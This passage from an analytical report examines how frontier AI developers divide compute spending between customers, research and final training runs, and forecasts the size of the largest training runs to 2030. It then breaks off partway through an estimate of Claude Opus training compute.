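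Even the developer may not know exactly how its computing is divided. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's registration statement describes planning its computing "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes how computing is allocated as one of three measures that would help the public follow AI development. The company's first estimates covered one week in July 2026. AI-driven research used about 12% of its research and development computing and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Gan notes that the safety figure relied on best-effort labels.

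### OpenAI's computing in 2024

The most detailed public breakdown is *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments*, which combines press reports with Epoch AI's own estimates for individual models. The Information and The New York Times reported that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on inference, and $1 billion on research computing. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI's accounts spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it put research computing in 2024 at $2 billion and the total at $6.8 billion. OpenAI has not explained how it separates training from research, so Epoch AI combined them into $5 billion of research and development.

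It then estimated how much of the $5 billion went to final training runs. Models come out some time after training, so it counted those that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive, it multiplied the likely number of chips by the likely training time and hourly price per chip. The low values for all three give about $130 million, and the high values about $1.2 billion. For the other models, it estimated the number of operations used in training and converted that into the cost of renting chips. The final runs came to roughly $500 million, or 10% of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development and 7% of its spending on all computing.

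The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so those for the last quarter are projections. They fit OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion that year, since spending $1.8 billion on inference would leave a plausible margin of about 50%. The estimate assumes that the accounts spread research costs over two years. If they spread them over three, the final runs' share falls only from 10% to about 8%.

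It is safe to conclude that final runs made up less than half of the $5 billion, because otherwise they would have cost at least $2.5 billion, more than twice the highest figure for GPT-4.5. The title's claim about "experiments" is less certain, because Epoch AI got the remaining $4.5 billion by subtracting the final runs from the total. That remainder also includes generated data, unreleased models and any time that rented chips stood idle.

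### Two smaller developers

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their research computing when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. They had also published most of their models, so Denain and Wu could make the same comparison.

| Developer | Period | Research and development computing | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
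| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

A developer that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments, because it can copy what already works. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's doesn't. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share is at least 12.2%. Three companies are too few to explain the differences, but they show that OpenAI's low share in 2024 was not unique.

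These are shares of spending. Final runs' share of operations is probably higher, because experiments waste more chip time when jobs fail and researchers stop to fix errors. Suppose final runs take 10% of the spending and reach 40% utilization, while everything else reaches 20%. The final runs then perform about 18% of the operations. An analyst who estimated a fleet's total operations from its average utilization, then took 10% of that total, would underestimate the operations in final runs.

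### The newest splits

OpenAI's spending on computing rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to a reported $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that about half of the 2025 total went to research and development and half to inference. Spending on inference grew about 4.5-fold over the year, while spending on research and development grew only 1.6-fold.

OpenAI's research budget was a poor guide even to whether its largest run would grow or shrink. The budget was growing in 2025, but Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's.

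Anthropic's audited accounts are firmer evidence than press reports, but they give only an upper limit. Gan uses the registration statement to calculate the most that Anthropic could have spent on computing for paying customers. The rest of the computing spending went to research, model development, internal use and free users.

| Developer and period | Computing | Serving users | Everything else |
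|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | 26% | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | at most 38% (paying customers) | at least 62% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | at most 27% (paying customers) | at least 73% |

If both of Anthropic's limits are close to the true shares, its spending on paying customers nearly doubled, from $2.6 billion a year to a rate of $4.8 billion, and its spending on everything else roughly tripled. It was unclear from the outages of spring 2026 whether Anthropic had protected its research or its service when chips were short. Based on these estimates, research seems to have kept the larger share, though some of the spending on "everything else" went to free users.

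Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its spending on computing for paying customers. The company had expected about $4.5 billion of revenue for 2025, according to reporting cited by Epoch AI, and earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Each dollar spent on computing for paying customers brought in roughly $1.70 of revenue in 2025 and $6.70 in early 2026. More efficient models, higher prices and tighter usage limits could all have contributed. An analyst who assumed that computing for customers must grow as fast as revenue would have greatly underestimated the computing left for research.

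The two companies' accounts are not quite comparable. OpenAI's inference figure includes its free users but excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Until April 2026, OpenAI received a share of Microsoft's revenue from this service, historically 20% according to Epoch AI, so it earned money from chips that were not included in its computing costs.

### How growth in users moves the split

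More users take chips away from research only if their demand grows faster than the developer can serve it. Roughly,

share for users next year = share this year × growth in tokens ÷ growth in capacity ÷ gain in efficiency

Capacity here means how many tokens the chips could produce with a fixed model. Efficiency covers smaller models and better software.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated both growth rates. For supply, it calculated how fast Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 model could run on the 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. During inference, the model first reads the whole request at once, which takes a time limited by the chips' arithmetic speed. It then writes one token at a time, and for each one the chips must fetch the model's parameters from memory. On a rack of 72 GB200 chips, fetching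 all 500 gigabytes takes about 0.9 milliseconds, whether the rack is serving one user or hundreds. Providers therefore serve many users together. With 8,000-token requests, memory remains the limit until a rack is serving about 870 users, but with 25,000-token requests, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 130.

Epoch AI then used 111 real tests to correct the calculation for delays and inefficiencies.

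| Length of request | Tokens the chips could write per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens (typical for coding agents) | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

Demand is harder to measure. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used as much as Meta's employees do, or as much as Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers, they would together use 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, by one estimate. The number of tokens processed by Google, and by all providers together, has grown about tenfold a year, while Epoch AI expects supply to grow 3.4-fold.

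At those rates, demand for requests of 25,000 tokens would overtake supply within five months if demand started at the top of the range, but only after about three years if it started at the bottom. The tenfold growth rate may overstate the growth in demand for large models, because the data don't show whether users want large models or small ones, and changes in price affect how much they use. Even the 4.6-fold growth in capacity to run AI agents, reported in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, is less than half the growth in tokens.

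If a developer uses half its chips to serve users, and demand for tokens grows tenfold in a year while its computing capacity grows 3.4-fold, serving users would take 147% of its fleet. Keeping the split even would require a 2.9-fold gain in efficiency. The developer could also serve fewer tokens than users want by raising prices or setting limits, as some have done. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic made subscribers use up their limits faster at peak hours and stopped some outside tools from using its flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator, as its coding tool Codex reached four million developers a week. Faster growth in demand therefore need not reduce training's share of computing if the developer leaves some of that demand unmet.

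### Moving chips between users and training

Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool" in the filing, which Gan quotes. To make this possible, the company spent years building software that assigns each job to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia or AMD, according to Forlini. It can therefore use capacity it bought for customers for research without buying more.

When fewer people are using a service, its developer can use the spare chips for research or training. If a service needs 100,000 H100s at its busiest hour but only 60,000 on average, an average of 40,000 are spare, which gives 960,000 chip-hours a day. Over 100 days at 40% utilization, they could perform 1.4 × 10^26 operations, more than most of the 2026 Claude models took to train.

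A normal pretraining run could not use most of this idle time, because its chips have to work together without interruption. The time is better suited to generating data and reinforcement learning attempts, since each piece of text is a separate job and the chips are already set up for inference. Google's method of training on loosely connected groups of chips might eventually allow pretraining during quiet hours too. But Anthropic also encourages customers to work outside peak hours, and the more they do, the fewer chips are idle at night.

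Replacing a model can free chips for longer. If the new model needs half as much computing per token, half of the chips that served the old one become available. With demand growing tenfold a year, users would need them again after about three and a half months, roughly the length of a frontier training run. The reverse happens when a developer releases a popular model and moves chips from training to serving it.

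Most of the chips in the leading developers' fleets can both train models and run them for users. Some specialized chips can't, such as Groq's processors, which were designed only to run finished models. Location and networking can matter as much as the chip. A small site without fast links to other sites can serve users well, but it adds little to a large pretraining run. Anthropic warned investors that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to its new needs.

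### A bigger model or more customers

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. This could mean that OpenAI is preparing a much larger model or that it expects many more customers. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that OpenAI's annualized revenue also tripled, from $13 billion to over $40 billion, in the year to August 2026, which makes the second explanation plausible.

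The readings are compatible. If the split stays even, research and development gets $25 billion, three times the 2025 amount. Even if three quarters goes to serving users, it gets $12.5 billion, about 50% more than in 2025. The table shows the combined size of all final runs in the year if they use 10% of research and development computing, as at OpenAI in 2024, or 23%, as at MiniMax. The sizes are calculated assuming H100s at $2 an hour and 40% utilization.

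| Share for users | Research and development | Final runs at 10% | Final runs at 23% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $25 billion | 1.8 × 10^27 | 4.1 × 10^27 |
| 75% | $12.5 billion | 9 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^27 |

The largest figure is more than four times the smallest, for the same $50 billion. A developer usually spreads its final runs over several models, so the largest run could be much smaller than any of these totals.

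A developer may also make a large purchase to run more experiments, which Tadepalli expects more productive researchers to need. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading developer will shift toward experiments, using 35% of its computing for them, 20% for generating training data, and only about 20% each for training runs and outside users. If that forecast is right, a developer could greatly increase its research budget while its final runs grew much more slowly.

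Some observations would help to tell these purposes apart.

| What to observe | More customers | A bigger model | More experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of serving users, as a share of computing | rises | falls | falls |
| Usage limits after new capacity opens | loosen | stay tight | stay tight |
| Where the new chips are | many sites will do | one campus, or sites with fast links | many sites will do |
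| Next flagship model | need not be larger | larger | need not be larger |

Developers' financial accounts are the best evidence of how they divide computing between customers and research, but they appear months after the spending. Changes in usage limits are visible at once, but a developer may loosen limits because its models have become cheaper to run, not because it has given users more computing. Of the three, only the location of the chips can show in advance whether a bigger training run is likely, but a well-connected campus can host experiments just as easily.

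Anthropic reports both its total revenue and its total computing costs, but a fall in the ratio of revenue to computing costs does not necessarily mean that a larger share of computing went to research. According to Sacra, the ratio fell from 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.72 in the third. Anthropic attributed the fall mainly to more expensive short-term capacity, which would lower the ratio even if the split had not changed.

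Anthropic's purchases show why it is hard to separate spending on computing for customers from spending on computing for research. In earlier internal projections reported by The Information, Anthropic planned to spend less than about $78 billion on training and running models through 2028, under a third of OpenAI's roughly $235 billion. By November 2026, it had $70.7 billion in payments falling due in a single year. Its revenue had risen sharply since the projections, and it had repeatedly said that it needed more computing to meet demand. Yet in the first half of 2026, at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. The most likely explanation is that revenue from customers made the larger purchases possible, but research received most of the chips, and typical final training runs remained small.

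## Forecasting the largest runs from investment trends

Contracts and construction sites show how much compute developers will have a year or two from now. To estimate the size of the largest training run in 2028 or 2030, forecasters extend past spending trends and calculate how many computing operations the projected spending would buy.

### The standard calculation

Most forecasts are a version of one equation:

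largest run = spending now × (yearly growth in spending)^years × operations per dollar now × (yearly growth in operations per dollar)^years × share for the largest run

For example, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI. You's estimate that this spending triples each year gives $150 billion for 2027. An H100 at $2 an hour and 40% utilization performs 7.2 × 10^17 operations per dollar. If that improves by a factor of 1.3 a year, $150 billion will buy 1.4 × 10^29 operations in 2027.

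The share of spending that goes to a single run has to come from a past case. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took 9.4 × 10^26 operations. At the same price per operation, a run of that size would cost $1.3 billion, or 2.6% of OpenAI's 2026 spending. Applying that share to 2027 spending gives a run of about 3.7 × 10^27 operations.

The last step is to add uncertainty. Suppose the spending could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the operations per dollar by a factor of 2, and the share by a factor of 3. Multiplying the worst cases gives a factor of 9, but all three errors are unlikely to be that large and point the same way. If they are independent, they combine as

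ln(total factor) = √((ln 1.5)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 3)²) ≈ 1.36

which is a factor of about 3.9. The forecast for 2027 then ranges from 9.4 × 10^26 to 1.4 × 10^28 operations. The low end equals the 2026 run, so even one year ahead the calculation can't rule out that the largest run will not grow at all. Most of the spread comes from the share.

In published forecasts, a computer usually draws each input at random from its range, repeats the calculation about a thousand times, and reports the middle and extremes of the results.

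### Epoch AI's projections to 2030

In May 2025, Epoch AI used this approach to project how many notable AI models would exceed various sizes. It started from the cost of the cluster used for the largest run, about $3 billion at the start of 2025, so it didn't have to estimate what share of a company's total spending went to that cluster. In the median scenario, runs start at 100 days and get about 13% longer each year. The run sizes in the table follow from these inputs if each H100 costs $34,000, including its share of servers and networking, and reaches 40% utilization.

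| | Start of 2025 | 2030, conservative | 2030, median | 2030, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster | $3 billion | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Computing speed per dollar (2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Length of the run | 100 days | 184 days | 184 days | 184 days |
| Largest run | 3 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^28 | 1.4 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^29 |
| Models above 10^26 operations | | 61 | 235 | 528 |

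To estimate the number of models from the size of the largest run, Epoch AI assumed that run sizes will follow the pattern seen since 2010, with a few near the largest and many far smaller. In the median scenario, the number of notable models released each year grows by 18% annually, and the number within a factor of ten of the largest run grows by 11%.

The cost of the cluster varies 33-fold between the extreme scenarios, but the number of models above 10^26 operations varies only about ninefold, even though the scenarios also differ in how many models developers release. By 2030, 10^26 operations would be an ordinary size, so the number above it would depend mostly on how many models there are. A forecast of that number can therefore be right even if the forecast of the largest run is badly wrong.

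The investment figures also aren't independent evidence about run sizes, because Epoch AI derived them from the historical growth in training compute rather than from past spending. Training compute grew by a factor of 4.6 a year. Epoch AI removed the parts due to better chips and longer runs and treated the remainder, a factor of about 3 a year, as growth in investment. When it tested the method on past data, it extrapolated training compute directly, so the tests didn't cover the step from dollars to operations. The projected counts were off by an average of 5 models over two years and 8.5 over five.

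The median scenario also grows more slowly than the 4.6-fold trend that Epoch AI says it continues. At threefold growth a year, $3 billion would reach about $730 billion in five years, but the scenario has a $200 billion cluster. Epoch AI had lowered that figure from roughly $300 billion after adding up the electricity that all the projected models would need. With a cluster of that size, the largest run grows about 3.4-fold a year. Even at that rate, it would have reached about 2.4 × 10^27 operations by September 2026, two and a half times the highest estimate for any model released by then.

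### Kumar and Manning's forecast to 2028

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started from the total computing used for AI and combined two growth rates. Epoch AI's database implied that training compute grew 6.3 times a year from 2017 to 2023, while AI 2027 forecast that computing for all AI work would grow 3.4 times a year. Kumar and Manning gave the second figure three times as much weight, a choice they call subjective, and got an average of 4.1 times a year.

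They then assigned 40% of the compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. In their forecast, the largest run takes between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute. They divided the total among models of different sizes using a pattern in the data, where models ten times as large have received, as a group, about ten times as much compute.

By their count, the models released in 2023 took 1.35 × 10^26 operations altogether. In a simplified forecast, this total grows 4.1 times a year to 9.3 × 10^27 in 2026, and the largest run takes about 5% to 50% of it, or between 4.7 × 10^26 and 4.7 × 10^27 operations. The highest estimate for a 2026 model is about 10% of the total, near the bottom of that range.

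The table shows their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets, beside Epoch AI's median for the same dates.

| By the end of | Above 10^25 (Kumar and Manning) | Above 10^26 (Kumar and Manning) | Above 10^26 (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | about 30 |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | |

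These forecasts matter to regulators because a fixed threshold, such as the 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act, covers more models every year. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run so far would instead cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, according to Kumar and Manning's median estimates.

Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within its 90% interval. This was an easy test because they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, which included those years. The two forecasts also rely on the same database, so their rough agreement adds little confidence.

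Nobody can yet check the 2026 counts properly, because many of the newest models have no compute estimate. Kaplan's disclosure about the Claude models suggests a lower count, since an observer could easily have assumed that all of a leading developer's new models exceeded 10^26 operations. It is also becoming less clear what counts as a separate model. Epoch AI counts several models developed from the same pretrained model as one. In reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic probably keep pretraining models they have already trained, in which case successive releases may share most of their training compute.

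### How well the historical growth rate still holds

Most published estimates put the historical growth of the largest training runs at 4 to 5 times a year. After five years, the run projected at the higher rate is about three times as large as the one projected at the lower rate.

The rate mainly describes models released before the middle of 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI said it had limited data from after early 2025 on closed frontier models, whose developers don't publish the details. The highest estimates since early 2025 are 5 × 10^26 operations in July 2025 and 9.4 × 10^26 in September 2026, or growth of only about 1.7 times a year.

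Growth in the largest runs may have slowed, or developers may have carried out larger runs that nobody has identified. Two estimates are too few to tell which. If growth has slowed, a shortage of money is unlikely to be the reason, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on computing has kept growing three- to fourfold a year. It is more likely that they are using a smaller share of their computing for the largest run.

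### The 2024 study of scaling to 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024, examined whether electric power, chip manufacturing, training data and the delays in passing messages between chips would allow training compute to keep growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030, an increase over GPT-4 similar to GPT-4's over GPT-2. It expected power to become the limit first, followed by chip production. It expected delays to limit runs only at between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 operations.

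The study assessed technical feasibility, so it did not predict that a developer would pay for such a run. The largest run would have to grow by a factor of about 3.5 each year from the highest 2026 estimate to reach that size by the end of 2030. That is slower than the historical rate but twice the growth rate between the two latest records.

Power still looks like a serious obstacle. If the largest data center's computing capacity kept doubling every seven months, as in Epoch AI's trend, it could perform 2 × 10^29 operations in 90 days by early 2030. But if its power use also kept doubling every 10 months, it would draw about 18 gigawatts, more than all 99 data centers on Epoch AI's November 2026 list combined. A run that large would almost certainly need several sites. Developers' progress in training across data centers makes this easier than it seemed in 2024.

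Training all of 2030's notable models, not just the largest, would take about 50 gigawatts in Epoch AI's median scenario from 2025. That is half of the roughly 100 gigawatts Epoch AI expected AI to have worldwide. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* found that AI's power use was split about equally between training, experiments and inference. Training's share would therefore have to rise from about a third to half, or AI's total power would have to reach about 150 gigawatts.

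Since 2024 the debate has moved from whether such growth is possible to whether anyone will pay for it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still found that the trends could continue to 2030. It listed changes in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research as the most credible reasons they might not. Epoch AI has also argued that longer waits for data centers and investors' caution would soon slow growth. The two positions are compatible because investors may decline to fund an expansion that suppliers could deliver.

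Others expect the slowdown somewhat later. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Without that success, repeating this decade's growth in pretraining would take until about 2050. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects that the 2031 model will use only 11 times as much pretraining compute as the 2028 model, which is growth of about 2.2 times a year.

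### How much room the leading developers have to grow

A developer can grow faster than the world's supply of chips by taking a larger share of it, but only until there is little left to take. Epoch AI illustrated this with OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose that together they have 20% of the world's AI computing, and that theirs grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold:

share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

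They would have 40% after about two and a half years and more than 80% after five. After that, their computing could grow barely faster than the world's, so either their growth would have to slow or investment in chips and data centers would have to speed up.

For computing power to keep growing fourfold a year, spending on AI chips and data centers would have to more than double annually, even as chips get cheaper. Epoch AI expected that spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Merely doubling each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, a level Epoch AI thinks is possible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth.

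Epoch AI's later estimates support the 20% starting point. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together had 18% of the world's working chips if new chips took one quarter to start running, and 24% if they took two. The forecast depends more on the growth rates. The last two rows of the table use Epoch AI's newer estimate that the world's computing grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, and they use the growth in OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending as a rough guide to the growth in their computing.

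| Starting share | Developers' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Years to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 times | 3 times | 4.8 |
| 15% | 4 times | 3 times | 5.8 |
| 20% | 3 times (OpenAI's spending) | 2.6 times | 9.7 |
| 20% | 4 times (Anthropic's spending) | 2.6 times | 3.2 |

Planned capacity suggests that the gap in growth rates may not last. OpenAI forecast that it would have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its power capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2025, down from threefold. By Parekh's figures, Anthropic's capacity will grow 1.9-fold in 2027 and about 1.6-fold in 2028. If computing power per gigawatt rises 40% a year, Anthropic's total computing power would grow about 2.7-fold and then 2.2-fold, little or no faster than the world's recent pace. Anthropic could still sign more contracts for those years.

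The two developers also have to persuade other users to give up chips, many of which are under long contracts. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the analyst Dylan Patel, argues that they can outbid everyone else because they earn more from each chip. Their share of the world's compute would have to grow by about 40% a year to rise from 18% at the end of 2025 to half by the end of 2028. That is faster than in Epoch AI's illustration, though Anthropic's recent rate of spending growth would be enough.

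If Google, Meta and SpaceXAI grew just as fast, the room for such growth would run out sooner. The five developers together had at least 38% of the AI computing capacity in operation at the end of 2025, and at Epoch AI's illustrative growth rates they would reach 80% in about two and a half years.

The limit applies to a developer's whole fleet, so the largest run could keep growing for a while after the fleet slowed. GPT-6 Astra used an estimated 17% of the compute OpenAI's end-of-2025 fleet could supply in 90 days. If OpenAI raised that share to half, its largest run would roughly triple without any new chips. That increase would equal less than nine months of growth at the historical rate.

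### What a slowdown would mean for capabilities

Whitfill and colleagues estimated how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay more capable AI. They measured capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the methods. With the same methods, ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. Methods improve through experiments, but new ideas get harder to find, so steady progress requires ever more computing for experiments. If training and experiments keep the same shares of a developer's research computing, then

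future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

Growth rates here are logarithmic, so if compute growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, its growth rate would halve. The time horizon would then double every 14 months instead of every seven.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of AI models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models were trained with similar methods but very different amounts of computing. A single relationship between computing and time horizon explained 91% of the variation within the families, although the gains seemed to level off for the largest models. If this leveling off is real, a slowdown would delay AI that can do week-long tasks by seven years instead of two.

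The main forecast uses OpenAI's 2025 projections of its own spending, under which compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the past trend implies. It would complete them 80% of the time seven years later than on the past trend. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown.

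The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates. OpenAI has changed its spending plans several times since then. The forecast will also be hard to check because, according to *My picture of the present in AI*, the best models are mostly too capable for METR's older tests of 50% reliability.

### Whether better methods can replace scale

If methods improve fast enough, developers may not need larger runs. At the sixfold yearly progress that Ho and colleagues estimate, a developer that kept its runs at 10^26 operations would gain more from a year of better methods than from a run 4.8 times as large with the old methods. But estimates of this rate vary widely. In 2025, Epoch AI gave a range of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year.

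Anthropic's disclosure is good evidence for the objection. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), some Claude models trained with less than 10^26 operations set new performance records, and Kaplan credits better methods. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than o3 in pretraining but scored lower on the same index, 137 against 149. Reinforcement learning probably explains much of the difference. The comparison is rough because the companies measured pretraining on different data and the capability tests used different settings.

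Finding better methods also takes computing. In the formula Tadepalli uses, doubling a developer's rate of progress without more research computing takes about 3.5 times as much research labor. Some methods may also bring large gains only in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a model design that is 1.1 times as efficient as the alternative at 10^20 operations but 4 times at 10^25. Davidson thinks this effect is real but probably small over the few months between a company's measurements of its progress.

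AI systems that do research could weaken the reply. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that computing, not labor, limits the search for better methods. When they added labor, halving the growth in computing still cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45%. But they assumed that labor grows by only a factor of 1.6 a year, like OpenAI's staff, and AI labor could grow much faster. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), a research note that its author calls rough, argues that AI could well keep speeding up its own improvement without more hardware.

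AI already appears to be speeding up research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's study that Anthropic had probably passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires that progress be twice as fast as the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, and that AI, rather than added computing, plausibly be the cause. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the study or see the unredacted version.

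In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) expect that compute for research will still matter when AI does most of the research. They roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of developers' compute from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI progress by a year.

The evidence from Anthropic doesn't show how far AI labor can replace computing, because the company's spending on computing was growing about fourfold a year while its AI systems took on more of the research. A leading developer whose research computing stayed flat while its AI systems kept improving would provide a better test.

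## Estimates for individual models, checked against disclosures

Forecasts of the largest runs rely on estimates for particular models, and developers rarely publish the figures needed to check them. OpenAI has not published such figures for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed an upper limit for most of its recent models, which led one careful outside analyst to cut an estimate by three quarters.

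### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5

Each new generation of GPT used to take about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. During 2025, OpenAI's computing capacity more than quadrupled, and Epoch AI expected its spending on research computing to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion.

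The main reason Epoch AI gives is a change in training method. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for the later stages. New reinforcement learning techniques, which produced the "reasoning" models, then made the later stages far more productive. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, a developer could cut pretraining tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, $20 million of pretraining now achieves what had taken $200 million, with $2 million of later training in both cases.

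OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time and computing power for the experiments. The techniques needed a lot of testing, which is slower and more expensive on a large model, and OpenAI also had to collect suitable tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI probably saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view.

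Others put more weight on different causes. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* points to hardware, because a large model generates text slowly on older servers, so fewer rounds of reinforcement learning fit into a few months. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that OpenAI designed GPT-5 to fit on servers with eight Nvidia chips, which would limit it to 300–900 billion parameters. *gw's Shortform* (2026) considers it common knowledge that OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years. These explanations are compatible with Epoch AI's, and none of them involves a shortage of money.

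The amount of reinforcement learning is the weakest point in the comparison. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can scale it up tenfold every four months. At that pace, spending of $2 million in September 2024 would reach $200 million by May 2025, three months before GPT-5's release, and GPT-5 would have cost as much as GPT-4.5. The finding therefore depends on Epoch AI's judgment that OpenAI couldn't scale up that much in time. It also depends on what counts as training. If GPT-5 learned from some text that GPT-4.5 wrote, GPT-4.5's run could arguably be added to GPT-5's total, and GPT-5 would then be larger by definition.

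Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5, because reinforcement learning would soon make up too much of the total to keep growing so fast. Its later estimate of 9.4 × 10^26 operations for GPT-6 Astra, the highest for any model, fits the prediction. Epoch AI made both the prediction and the estimate, so this isn't an independent check.

### How Nesov estimated Claude Opus 4.x

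Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, has published unusually explicit estimates for Anthropic's Opus models. Opus was the company's largest model class until it added Mythos and Fable in 2026. Nesov started from the chips Anthropic could have trained on, then used its servers' memory and the prices it charges to work out what kind of model would fit.

Nesov inferred the number of chips from Anthropic's December 2024 remark that Project Rainier would have five times the computing power used to train its current leading models. He took this to mean a system of about 400,000 Trainium2 chips, which match about 250,000 H100s in 8-bit speed. A fifth of that is 50,000 H100s. "Current leading models" could have meant Opus 3, the newest Opus model on sale at the time, but Nesov guessed Anthropic meant Opus 4, which it had probably already pretrained.

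Nesov assumed three months of training at 40% utilization in the 8-bit format, in which an H100 has a peak speed of 2 × 10^15 operations a second:

50,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

The next step was to find how large a model would make the best use of that much compute. Meta's experiments for Llama 3 pointed to about 40 training tokens per parameter. Other research suggested three times as many per active parameter for a mixture-of-experts model that uses an eighth of its parameters at a time. With N active parameters and 120N tokens, the parameter formula gives

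6 × N × 120N ≈ 3 × 10^26, so N ≈ 650 billion

The model would have read about 78 trillion tokens.

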